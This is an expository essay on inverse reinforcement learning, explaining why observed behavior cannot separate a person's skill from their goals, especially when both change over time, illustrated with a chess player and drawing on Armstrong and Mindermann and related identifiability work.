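# Telling changes in skill from changes in goals: what human behavior alone cannot show

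## Inferring what a person wants from what the person does

People's choices reveal something about their preferences, and several fields have developed methods for inferring preferences from records of choices. An economist who watches commuters pick between a toll road and a slower free one can estimate how much an hour is worth to them. Computer scientists use a similar approach called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). From recorded sequences of actions, such as the turns a driver took, they compute a numerical description of what the driver wanted. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes two applications of these methods. Economists estimated the preferences of Danish car owners to predict the effects of cutting the country's very high tax on new cars, and another team fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters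 to 110 million trips from Google Maps.

All such methods face a common difficulty, which is that a person's actions depend on both what the person wants and how well the person pursues it. A driver who takes the slow road may enjoy the scenery or may never have found the fast road, and the record of turns would be the same either way. If the driver's habits change over the years, either the driver's tastes or the driver's skill may have changed.

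### Policy, reward and planner

A *state*, written s, is the situation in which a person chooses, such as the position on the board in chess. An *action*, a, is one of the available options. The person's *policy*, π(a|s), is the probability of taking action a in state s. An observer can learn the policy by counting. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) notes that the share of visits to s on which the person chose a approaches π(a|s) as the record grows. Observation can reveal nothing more than the policy, because no statistical test can tell apart the records of two people with the same policy in the same surroundings.

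The *reward* is a numerical description of what the person wants. It is written u(a) for a single choice and r(s,a) for a sequence of choices, where r(s,a) covers only the immediate payoff. The *planner* is the rule that turns a reward into a policy, π = F(r), where F includes all the person's limits and biases, such as how far ahead she looks and what she tends to overlook. A perfect planner would always choose the best action, but people do not. As evidence, Rawat and Rust note that the program AlphaZero can beat any human player at chess. *Skill* in the broad sense means the whole of F, and in the narrow sense it means a single number, β, which measures how reliably a person picks the better option.

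A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data on behavior, together with the stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. For a known planner F, the reward is identifiable when F(r₁) = F(r₂) only if r₁ = r₂. If two different rewards produce the same behavior, observing more of that behavior cannot distinguish them.

### The softmax model and a chess player

Most work in this area assumes that people choose by the *softmax* rule, which economists call the logit model. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value times β:

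π(a) = exp(β·u(a)) / Σ_b exp(β·u(b))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the options and makes the probabilities add up to one. It cancels when one compares two options, which leaves a simple expression for the *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of two choice probabilities:

log[π(a)/π(b)] = β·(u(a) − u(b))

*Choice with multiple alternatives*, a short teaching note by Bierlaire, works out the two extremes of β. As β falls to zero, the person picks at random among all the options. As β grows without limit, the person always takes the best option, or splits evenly between options tied for best. In between, the person makes fewer errors as the gap in value between the options grows. With β = 1 and two options, a person chooses the better one 88% of the time when the gap is 2, and 98% of the time when it is 4.

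These errors are useful to the observer. A perfect planner always plays the better move, so the observer learns which move is better but not by how much. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward that is the same everywhere makes every action optimal, so it fits whatever a perfect planner does. Under the softmax rule, an indifferent person would choose each of two moves half the time, so choosing one 88% of the time rules out indifference.

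Suppose a club chess player repeatedly chooses between two moves, one stronger than the other. In January she picks the stronger move 88% of the time, so the log-odds are ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2.0. By October she picks it 73% of the time, and the log-odds have fallen to about 1.0. One explanation is that she has become a weaker player. The stronger move matters to her as much as ever, but her β has halved, so she misses it more often. The other is that she cares less about winning and plays for fun. She judges moves as well as before, but the difference in value to her between a sound move and an amusing one has halved. Both explanations predict log-odds of 1.0, and therefore the same 73%.

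### What stays open even with a known planner

Choosing between those accounts would be hard enough if everything else about her were known. But some freedom in the reward remains even for a person who never changes and whose planner the observer knows. (An unknown planner adds a good deal more.) To see how much, the softmax rule has to cover sequences, since a chess move matters mostly for what comes after it. Write Q(s,a) for the full value of an action:

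Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[V(s')]

Here s' is the next state, E is the average over possible next states, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts the future. V(s) is the value of being in state s before the person chooses an action. It equals (1/β)·log Σ_a exp(β·Q(s,a)), a smoothed version of the largest Q in that state. The person applies the softmax rule to Q instead of u, so the log-odds of two actions in a state equal β times the difference between their Q values. As Rawat and Rust stress, the policy therefore reveals only differences in Q within each state, not the level of Q.

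The simplest consequence is that adding a constant to every reward leaves behavior unchanged. Amin and Singh call this constant background reward that the agent gets for free. The result holds only if the length of the episode is fixed or otherwise controlled, as *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behavior, makes explicit. A chess player who received an extra point for every move, and nothing after the game ended, would have a reason to drag out lost positions.

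Rescaling is the ambiguity that matters most for the chess player. Doubling all of a perfect planner's rewards doesn't change its best action, and in Amin and Singh's phrase it makes no difference whether the reward comes "in dollars or cents". For a softmax planner, doubling the rewards doubles the log-odds, so an observer who knew β would also know the scale of the reward. But β has no meaning until someone has chosen the units of reward, because the formula uses only the product of β and the reward r, so (β, r) and (β/k, k·r) give the same policy for any positive k. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), a paper on inferring the rewards of competing players, notes that a highly rational player in a low-stakes game behaves just like a highly irrational player in a high-stakes one.

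Amin and Singh regard both of these freedoms as superficial, and for a perfect planner they are. A perfect planner with rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) in four states behaves exactly like one with rewards (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) in every possible environment, so the two sets of numbers describe the same incentives. The two sets may not be equivalent for someone whose reliability can vary.

*Reward shaping* goes deeper. Pick any function h that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward r(s,a) with

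r(s,a) + γ·E[h(s')] − h(s)

The person collects h on arriving in a state and pays it back on leaving. Over a long sequence the payments cancel, except for a fixed amount that depends on the starting state and that no later choice can affect. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives a short proof for the softmax planner, which runs as follows. Guess that the new values are Q(s,a) − h(s) and V(s) − h(s). Insert the guess into the equation for Q: the two terms in γ·E[h(s')] cancel and Q(s,a) − h(s) remains, so the guess is correct. Every action in state s has lost the same amount, the differences between actions are as before, and so is the policy. (Adding a constant c to every reward is the special case in which h equals −c/(1 − γ) in every state.)

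Cao and colleagues show that if β, the discount factor and the environment are known, the observed policy leaves only the value function V undetermined. Any V is possible, and for each one, exactly one reward reproduces the policy. With 100 positions and two candidate moves in each, the reward consists of 200 numbers. The policy supplies only 100, one probability per position, because the probabilities of the two moves sum to one. Behavior in this environment therefore leaves 100 numbers undetermined, one for each position. Cao and colleagues also prove that behavior in a second, sufficiently different environment can determine them up to a constant.

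### The reward that always fits

One member of this family shows how little a perfect fit proves. Set β = 1 and let the reward be the logarithm of the policy itself, r(s,a) = log π(a|s). If V is zero in every state, then Q(s,a) = log π(a|s). The exponentials of these Q-values are the action probabilities, which add up to one, and the logarithm of one is zero, so the assumption about V is consistent. The softmax rule then gives π(a|s) exactly. For other values of β, the reward is log π(a|s)/β. The construction works for any policy that gives every action some chance, whether a grandmaster's or a beginner's. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses this reward as a convenient representative of all the rewards that fit the same behavior.

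The log-policy reward is usually a wrong account of what the person wants. Rawat and Rust show that it equals the true reward plus a shaping term, γ·E[V(s')] − V(s), with V computed from the true reward, so it mixes what the person likes about an action with what she expects the action to lead to. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that a chess player can sacrifice a piece and reach a position worth 3 to her, or exchange pieces and reach one worth 1, and that she cares nothing for either move in itself. The log-odds of sacrificing are 2, so she sacrifices 88% of the time. The log-policy reward is −0.13 for the sacrifice and −2.13 for the exchange, as though she liked giving up pieces for its own sake. Now suppose she meets an opponent who knows the defense, and the sacrifice leads to a position worth 0. Her true reward now implies log-odds of −1, or a sacrifice in 27% of games. The log-policy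 reward still implies 88%, because under it every later position is worth zero, whoever the opponent is.

If a person ignored the future, log π would be correct up to a constant in each state. Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods tacitly assume that the person does ignore it.

### Two fields, one model and a convention

Economists arrived at these equations first. In their version, *dynamic discrete choice*, the person always takes the best action, but its value includes a shock that only the person can see. If the shocks follow a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel, the choices look random to an observer and obey the softmax rule. The spread of the shocks is the *scale parameter*, σ = 1/β. Computer scientists derived the same equations more than a decade later by giving the person a bonus for entropy, that is, for keeping choices unpredictable. Rawat and Rust trace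 how the two literatures began independently and reached the same choice probabilities and value equations. Kang proves the equivalence when both noise scales equal one, and concludes that no record of states and actions can distinguish the two models.

The equivalence makes it hard to call β skill, because the softmax formula fits a clumsy player and a whimsical one equally well. In the economists' version, the chess player made her 12% of weaker moves for reasons the observer could not see, perhaps to try an opening, so they were not mistakes. Rawat and Rust doubt that people have any taste for entropy as such. An early Bayesian form of IRL did treat the randomness as error in optimizing, which is closest to the everyday idea of skill, but Rawat and Rust find relatively little work in either field on inferring the rewards of people who optimize imperfectly.

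Both fields settle the open questions by convention. To resolve the ambiguity left by shaping, economists often assume that the reward of one action is known in every state. In Rust's classic study of bus maintenance, that action was replacing the engine. Kang calls this assumption a normalization that excludes no preferences. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong value can spoil predictions for new circumstances even though the model still fits perfectly. These judgments are compatible, because Kang is discussing the behavior a model can represent, while Rawat and Rust are discussing what happens when the environment changes.

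The usual convention is to fix the scale by setting β to 1. Bierlaire explains that the data determine only the products of β and the coefficients in the value function, so one may as well fix β and estimate the coefficients. He warns that a parameter the data cannot identify still exists, and that this matters when one applies the model in a specific context.

As long as the person stays the same, fixing β by convention only sets the scale of the rewards, like choosing between miles and kilometers. Setting β to 1 makes the chess player's January value gap 2.0, and setting it to 2 makes the gap 1.0, but the forecast for February is 88% either way. Relative rewards don't change either. A commuter's value of time, for example, is the ratio of two coefficients, one on minutes and one on money, and β multiplies both, so it cancels out. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* adds the condition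 that times and prices do not depend on factors the model omits.

That comparison is valid only if β stays the same. If an analyst sets β to 1 for both the January and October games, the player's estimated value gap falls from 2.0 to 1.0, and the analyst will report that the player now cares half as much about the better move. But a β of 0.5 and a gap of 2.0 would fit the October games equally well. Using the same β for both months assumes that the player's skill didn't change, and the reported loss of interest follows from that assumption.

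## Why a fixed planner and a fixed reward cannot both be recovered

The observer assumed that the chess player followed a softmax rule, so the only unknown in the planner was the number β. Real people also forget, misjudge odds and stop looking ahead too early, and nobody has fully described how they turn what they want into what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that if the whole planner is unknown, behavior alone cannot rule out any reward. Their result applies to a person whose planner and reward never change, so the problem exists even without drift.

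### Any reward fits any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann consider the easiest case for the observer, who knows the environment and the person's entire policy π and can therefore predict the person's actions perfectly. The observer must still find a *decomposition*, meaning a planner F and a reward r with F(r) = π. For simplicity, the policy assigns a single action to each state, although the setting can also represent behavior that looks random.

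The first part of their Theorem 1 is that for every policy π and every reward r, some planner F satisfies F(r) = π. To prove this, let F be the planner that returns π for every reward. The second part is true by definition, since if a planner can produce π, some reward makes it do so. Behavior can therefore rule out a planner if no reward would make that planner act as the person does, but it cannot rule out a reward.

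More environments don't help when the planner is unknown, because they only add situations to the policy, and the one-line proof works for the longer policy too. With a known softmax planner, a second environment could determine the reward up to a constant.

The same gap appears when an observer tries to infer the reward with Bayes' rule. The observer needs P(π|r), the probability that a person with reward r would behave this way. That equals the sum over all planners F of P(π|r,F)·P(F), so it depends on how likely the observer thought each planner was before seeing any behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to Hume's argument that facts about what is never establish what ought to be without a further premise.

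### Decompositions that fit anyone

Suppose a chess player always exchanges pieces in positions where a sacrifice would win. The natural account is that she wants to win and overlooks the sacrifice. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three *degenerate* decompositions that fit her behavior equally well, and would fit anyone else's. Two of them use a reward r_π, which is 1 for the action the person takes in each state and 0 for every other action.

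| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the player |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π for every reward | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing and makes these moves anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | r_π | She wants to make exactly the moves she makes |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −r_π | She wants to avoid exactly those moves and always fails |

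The greedy planner reproduces her play because only the move she makes has a reward of 1. This adapts the log-policy reward to a planner that makes no errors. The anti-greedy version also works because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the chosen move unchanged. In general, for any planner F, define −F by (−F)(r) = F(−r). If F(r) = π, then (−F)(−r) = F(r) = π, so every decomposition has an opposite that fits equally well. The opposite of the natural account is a player who wants to lose but often wins because she is bad at pursuing that goal.

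Less contrived rewards can also fit the same behavior. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an informal precursor of the paper, describes an agent that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses another. The agent may value the first button, and the switch may override its will, as coercive brain surgery would. It may always have valued the second button, and the switch may free it from an annoying social obligation. Or the switch may change which button gives it pleasure. Someone who knew the agent's complete algorithm would still have no basis for choosing among these explanations.

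### What a wrong choice could cost

All these decompositions predict the same moves, so an observer who only wants to predict or imitate the player can ignore the problem. It matters to a helper who wants to act on her behalf or do better than she does. *Regret* is how much less reward the helper's policy earns than the best policy would. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines that receive false reports of their reward. For any policy the helper follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have.

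Suppose a helper can decide the results of ten games, and the player's reward is either one point per win or one point per loss. If the helper arranges k wins, the regret is 10 − k in the first case and k in the second. One of these must be at least 5, half of the worst possible regret of 10. A helper who arranges all wins or all losses risks the full 10.

Everitt and colleagues prove the general case the same way. They take rewards between 0 and 1 and pair each reward r with its reverse, 1 − r. A policy that earns G over t steps under r earns t − G under the reverse. Its two regrets therefore add up to the gap between the best and worst totals any policy could earn under r, so the larger regret is at least half that gap.

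In the peer reviews that NeurIPS (2018) published with the paper, one reviewer objected that this theorem was hardly new. The objection was fair, and the final paper credits the bound to Everitt and colleagues. The reviewer considered the argument about simplicity a more important contribution.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and scientists usually choose the simplest. The same preference would not eliminate the degenerate decompositions, which are close to the simplest possible by the measure Armstrong and Mindermann use. That measure is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of an object.

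The argument starts from the simplest decomposition that fits. A short program obtains π by applying that decomposition's planner to its reward. A few more instructions turn π into a degenerate decomposition. The indifferent one needs an instruction to ignore the reward. The greedy one needs a rule that assigns a reward of 1 when an action matches π, and a loop that searches for the highest reward. If these additions never take more than c bits, each degenerate decomposition is at most c bits longer than the simplest one.

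Reversing a decomposition is even easier, since it takes only two minus signs to turn (F, r) into (−F, −r) or back again. Neither pair's description can therefore be much longer than the other's. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that complexity does not distinguish a reasonable reward from its negative.

Physicists can ignore the fact that anyone could insert a double negation into their theories, because the altered theory would make the same predictions, which for most purposes is all they need. But according to *preferences as an instinctive stance*, a later essay on the subject, people attribute preferences to someone in order to satisfy those preferences, not to predict the person better, and for that purpose a reversed sign is the worst possible error. The comparison with physics therefore doesn't show that the argument proves too much.

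Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. One could penalize running time, because the greedy planner must run π once for every available action, but Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this penalty with a planner that detects a reward built from π and runs π only once. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate decompositions, but it still allows a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy planner in the rest.

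### What is proved and what is conjectured

The proofs about complexity depend on the programming language used to measure it. One could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true planner and reward, and every other decomposition takes pages to write. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if converting any decomposition into a degenerate or reversed one adds at most c bits. Their propositions hold for such languages, provided c is small. They argue that ordinary languages qualify, because finding the highest-reward action takes only a loop and a comparison. But they give no figure for c, and they acknowledge that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

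In most uses of Occam's razor, the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, because the data eventually rule out the wrong hypotheses. That can't happen here, since every decomposition fits all possible data. Choosing a language with a built-in library of human psychology would make the natural account of the chess player short, but that choice would itself be an assumption about what people want and how they err.

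The propositions show that the degenerate decompositions are nearly the simplest, but the reasonable one could still be simpler, in which case Occam's razor might find it. A typical simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit, so if the reasonable decomposition were even 20 bits simpler than a degenerate one, it would be about a million times more probable. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need the reasonable decomposition to be considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They state this only as a conjecture (Conjecture 9), where "reasonable" means in agreement with human judgments about rationality, and they call their arguments for it mostly qualitative.

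One argument is that human error is intricate. In an experiment on the *anchoring bias*, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable planner must specify how large this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This intricacy alone proves little, because the policy includes the same purchases and is just as intricate. The argument depends on whether the reasonable decomposition contains information that the policy lacks.

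Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable decomposition of behavior into a planner and a reward takes more information to specify than a degenerate one, because it has to settle which parts of the behavior are errors, and people judge this differently. American and Indian subjects explained the same acts in systematically different ways. In the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles, people disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds after hearing the arguments. A reasonable decomposition implies, for every state, how far the person falls short of her own best action, while the degenerate ones imply the same shortfall everywhere.

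This is Armstrong and Mindermann's best argument, but it isn't conclusive. The brain may contain something like a planner working on a reward. If so, the shortest program for the person's behavior might use both, and the map of her errors would add almost nothing to its length. They also say that thousands of years of thought about rationality have produced no simple recipe for finding such a decomposition. They describe this as indicative but not a proof, and nobody has written down a person's complete policy either.

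The draft reviewed at NeurIPS included a formal theorem that assumed the map of errors was complex even given the policy. One reviewer called this assumption strong and unjustified, and noted that the constant could be large. The reviewer found a later explanation convincing, but the final paper still presents only a conjecture. Another reviewer complained that the paper contained no human data. Such data could not affect Theorem 1, which already assumes the observer has every possible observation of behavior, but they could affect the conjecture, for example by showing how the brain computes choices. Even if the conjecture is false, an observer relying on simplicity would have to tell a reward from its opposite by the complexity that two minus signs add.

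### Why people agree about each other's goals

In everyday life, people seem able to tell goals from mistakes. Nearly everyone would say that the chess player wants to win, and that paying more for chocolate because of one's social security number is a mistake rather than a taste. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their theorem applies to human observers too. If people agree, they must share prior beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs *normative assumptions*. Observing behavior could not have established such an assumption, because it favors one decomposition over another that fits the same behavior. We would expect widespread agreement if people share these assumptions, so the agreement doesn't show that the assumptions are unnecessary.

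If the observer asks the player what she wants, her answer is another action to interpret. She might say she wants to win because she does, or because she wants to lose and always misreports her wishes. The observer has to assume that she is sincere. That assumption is often sensible, but someone thanking a relative for an unwanted present may be insincere, so it needs exceptions, and each exception is another judgment about people.

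Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an observer could also look inside the person, and illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the last two tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he will. These rewards are exact opposites, and the call fits both. Her algorithm could show which reward she has. If she wants the money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, but if she wants Bob to win, she estimates it from his manner and calls if it is below one half. This evidence goes beyond behavior, and using it requires the observer to know what the quantities in her head represent.

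Armstrong and Mindermann note that, in practice, one could watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards. If she calls with the better hand, she presumably wants money. That inference also requires the normative assumption that she doesn't make mistakes when she knows the relevant facts.

### When knowing the planner is still not enough

Suppose the observer knows the right planner. If it is the softmax planner, the observer still cannot use behavior to tell a reward from its shaped versions. This ambiguity is harmless in one respect, because all the shaped rewards have the same best policy in the same environment. Skalse and Abate (2025) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that this agreement depends on how the person discounts the future.

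The softmax model uses *exponential* discounting, in which a reward t steps away has weight γ^t. Experiments suggest that people are closer to *hyperbolic* discounting, with weight 1/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. Hyperbolic weights can make people change their plans merely because time has passed. In an example by Skalse and Abate, with k = 1, joining a gym has reward −1, exercising has reward −16, the benefits of exercise, which come one step later, have reward 30, and going home has reward 0. Before joining, a person values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she prefers it to going home. Once she is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she prefers to go home. A *naïve* person does not foresee this change and pays for a membership she never uses, while a *sophisticated* person foresees it and never joins.

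Now suppose a naïve person chooses by the softmax rule, with β and k both known. At the gym, the log-odds of exercising rather than leaving are β·(x + y/2), where x is the value of exercising and y the value of the benefits. The observer learns that x + y/2 = −1. The true values, x = −16 and y = 30, give that result, but so do x = −1 and y = 0. If joining is worth +1 instead of −1 in the second case, the odds of joining don't change either. The first person would benefit greatly from exercise but gives in to impatience, while the second gets nothing out of it. An adviser who ignored delay would compute x + y, which is 14 for the first and −1 for the second, and would give them opposite advice.

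Skalse and Abate prove that the problem is general. In nearly all environments where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, every reward has an alternative that produces the same behavior but has a different best policy for an exponential discounter. The exception is when γ equals the weight that the observed person gives to a reward one step away. In the gym example, the alternative rewards lead to different advice only if the adviser wants to correct how the person weighs time. An adviser who counts the person's impatience as part of what she wants can let her keep choosing as she does. Whether impatience belongs to the planner or the reward is again a normative question.

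### What recent work assumes instead

Recent methods for learning from imperfect people all make some assumption about the planner. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes irrational behavior to imperfect memory. It requires the researcher to choose a model of memory and to know how the environment works. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) assumes *rational inattention*, meaning that people weigh the benefit of information against the cost of acquiring it. The method uses choices in several environments to find a range of possible utilities and information costs, not unique values. The type of error is also open to dispute. Rawat and Rust cite research that attributes the suboptimal play of professional tennis players to distorted beliefs, but behavior alone may not distinguish distorted beliefs from an inability to optimize.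 Another approach learns the planner from tasks whose rewards the researcher already knows.

A less detailed assumption is a limit on how badly people perform. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) observe several people who share a reward and assign each a maximum shortfall from the best possible performance. They keep only the rewards under which nobody exceeds their limit. Each additional person can shrink this set but never enlarge it, and if the limits are correct, the set always contains the true reward.

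In a simulated grid with 20 shortcuts, Kim and colleagues gave each demonstrator knowledge of just one. They measured how far the truly best behavior fell short of optimal under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this error fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard method based on the softmax model, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. So an observer can learn the best behavior from people who don't exhibit it themselves, provided that together they know enough about the task.

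The limits on performance add information that behavior alone does not provide. A tight limit rules out the explanation that a player always does the opposite of what she wants. Observing several people rules out the reward r_π built from one person's moves, if the others act differently enough. But a reward that is the same everywhere satisfies any set of limits, because everyone is optimal under it. To avoid this reward, Kim and colleagues choose the reward that most separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy they assume to be worse. They acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice and suggest treating them as settings to tune.

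In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person who is still learning what she likes, such as someone who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If all an observer can assume is that her average shortfall in reward eventually vanishes, the observer can still learn which action is best by guessing that it is the one she took last. But they prove that no method can reliably recover how much she values the alternatives under that assumption. To recover the size of the rewards, they assume that she follows a softmax rule with a known β and that her own estimates of the rewards converge to the truth. Both results require the true reward to stay the same while she learns, so they do not cover a person whose tastes change as her skill improves.

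## What becomes unrecoverable when skill and reward both change

Suppose the person changes, and the observer has enough data to measure her policy exactly in each month. When she stayed the same, the softmax model left the unit of reward undetermined, but any unit would do. Now the model leaves a separate number undetermined for each month, and choosing those numbers amounts to deciding how she changed.

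### A single choice repeated over time

Write β_t for her skill at date t and u_t for her reward. The log-odds of two actions are

log[π_t(a)/π_t(b)] = β_t·(u_t(a) − u_t(b))

When skill and reward can both change, multiplying β_t by any positive number c_t and dividing u_t by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. Because c_t can vary in any way from one date to the next, the data fit any history of skill, provided that reward strength is rescaled at each date to offset it.

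Economists have the same result for models of choice. Castelein, Fok and Paap (2020), in *A multinomial and rank-ordered logit model with inter- and intra-individual heteroscedasticity*, write an option's utility as a weighted sum of its attributes plus noise, where the weights represent the person's tastes and σ_t is the scale of the noise. Dividing everything by σ_t doesn't change which option has the highest utility, so choices reveal only the ratio of the weights to σ_t. When both may change over time, they point out, only assumptions about their distributions can separate them. Most models therefore let just one vary. Castelein and colleagues hold tastes fixed and let the noise vary because they want to study fatigue in surveys, and they cite three models that do the reverse.

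The chess player's log-odds of choosing the stronger move fell from 2.0 in January to 1.0 in October. If we set her January skill to 1, the January value gap is 2.0, and at least four explanations of the October figure fit equally well.

| Explanation | β in October | Value gap in October | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill halves | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Reward strength halves | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Skill doubles, strength falls to a quarter | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
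| Skill falls to a quarter, strength doubles | 0.25 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

These accounts differ even on the direction of change. She may have become a much better player and almost stopped caring, or become much worse and care more than ever. Steady results would not show that she had stayed the same, either. If she had still picked the stronger move 88% of the time in October, her skill might have halved while her interest doubled.

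Psychiatrists meet the same ambiguity in anhedonia, the loss of pleasure that is a central symptom of depression. *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, a meta-analysis of laboratory tasks, found that reward feedback has less effect on people who report anhedonia. It is unclear whether these people are less sensitive to the reward itself or have more trouble learning from it. Some researchers have attributed depressed people's behavior in such tasks to a higher *temperature* (1/β). *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders*, a review of this work, warns that a rise in temperature can offset a rise in value, and that the two can be difficult to tell apart in practice.

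Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves a close relative of the softmax result. Xing studies people who compare pairs of answers written by AI systems, and lets β stand for the attention a person gives to each comparison. With dates in place of comparisons, the algebra is the same. Xing also calculates the *Fisher information*, which measures how strongly the probability of the data responds to small changes in the unknown quantities. If Δ is the value gap and q the choice probability, the information about (Δ, β) in one choice is the matrix

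q(1 − q) · [ β², βΔ ; βΔ, Δ² ]

The second row is the first multiplied by Δ/β, so the matrix has rank one. Choices therefore carry no information about a change in which Δ rises by a small percentage and β falls by the same percentage. Recording more choices only scales the matrix, so the information about this change stays at zero.

Skill can differ a great deal even when everyone faces the same gaps. Xing reanalyzes an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenter had set the angles, so the gaps were known and each person's β could be estimated directly. The estimates ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. An analyst who didn't know the angles and assumed the same β for everyone would have concluded that the gaps were six times as large for some participants as for others. Even the direct estimates are hard to interpret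 as skill. Xing notes that β here combines attention, effort and sharpness of sight, so a low β may reflect poor eyesight or a lack of effort.

### Sequences of choices

In a sequence, each action also affects what the person can do later, and the observer has even more freedom in how to explain the behavior. Cao and colleagues derive all the rewards that fit a given policy when the reward may change from step to step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, use the same formula and note that a changing reward adds new ambiguity at every step. Both papers hold β fixed, but a simple extension lets it change too.

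Let the steps run from t = 0 to T − 1, and let π_t be the observed policy, which gives every action some chance. Choose any path of positive skills β_t. Choose any function ν_t(s) that assigns a number to each state at each step, with ν_T = 0 in every state. Then the reward

r_t(s,a) = (1/β_t)·log π_t(a|s) + ν_t(s) − γ·E[ν_{t+1}(s')]

makes a softmax planner behave exactly as observed. To check this, work backward from the end, where nothing remains to be gained and the value V_T is zero, the same as ν_T. Suppose that V_{t+1} = ν_{t+1} at some later step. Adding the discounted future value to r_t cancels the last term and leaves

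Q_t(s,a) = (1/β_t)·log π_t(a|s) + ν_t(s)

Multiplying by β_t and exponentiating gives π_t(a|s)·exp(β_t·ν_t(s)). The action probabilities add up to one, so the sum over actions is exp(β_t·ν_t(s)). The softmax rule divides each exponential by this sum, which leaves π_t(a|s). Taking the logarithm of the sum and dividing by β_t gives ν_t(s), so V_t = ν_t, and we can repeat the argument one step earlier.

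For a given skill path, every reward that fits the behavior has this form. If ν_t is that reward's value function V_t, the softmax rule rearranges into the same formula.

A longer record doesn't help, because each step adds more unknowns than observed probabilities, whereas a person who never changes adds no unknowns. In the earlier example of 100 positions with two moves each, every step has 201 unknowns, counting β, and 100 observed probabilities. After ten steps there are 2,010 unknowns and 1,000 observed probabilities, which leaves 1,010 free numbers: 1,000 values of ν and ten of β. In general, n states and T steps leave T(n + 1) free numbers, however many actions there are.

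The formula also assumes that the player foresees her own changes, because V_{t+1} depends on her later skill and wants. If she instead expects at every date to stay as she is, each date is a separate problem with a constant reward, and the static formula of Cao and colleagues applies. The simple trade of (β_t, r_t) for (c_t·β_t, r_t/c_t) then still leaves her behavior unchanged.

For a player with foresight the trade is more complicated. If c changes between one step and the next, the new reward has to be

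r_t/c_t + γ·(1/c_t − 1/c_{t+1})·E[V_{t+1}(s')]

The player from the earlier example values a sacrifice at 3 and an exchange at 1, purely for the positions they lead to. With β = 1, her log-odds of sacrificing are 2. An observer who wrongly believes that her skill will halve after this move has to double the later rewards to account for her later play. The positions are then worth 6 and 2, and the predicted log-odds are 4. To get back to 2, the observer must add an immediate reward of −3 for the sacrifice and −1 for the exchange, as though she disliked giving up pieces. In a sequence of choices, a wrong account of skill can therefore lead the observer to attribute likes and dislikes that the person doesn't have. The extra term is small when c hardly changes from one step to the next. A chess player's skill drifts over months and a game lasts hours, so within a game the simple trade between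 skill and reward is nearly exact.

### Arbitrary planners

If the planner is unrestricted, any sequence of policies is compatible with any sequence of rewards. To prove this, let F_t be the planner for date t that returns π_t whatever the reward. This repeats the proof for an unchanging person at each date. The result also follows directly from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because they note in a footnote that a state may include the whole history. Such a state includes the date, so a policy that changes over time becomes a single fixed policy on a larger set of states.

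Two simple accounts are therefore always available, and no record of the player's games could refute either. One is that only her skill changed, in which case her reward can be anything as long as it stays the same, and the planner changes over time. The other is that only her goals changed. The planner is then always softmax with β = 1 and ignores the future, and her reward at each date is log π_t.

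### Separating noise from taste across people

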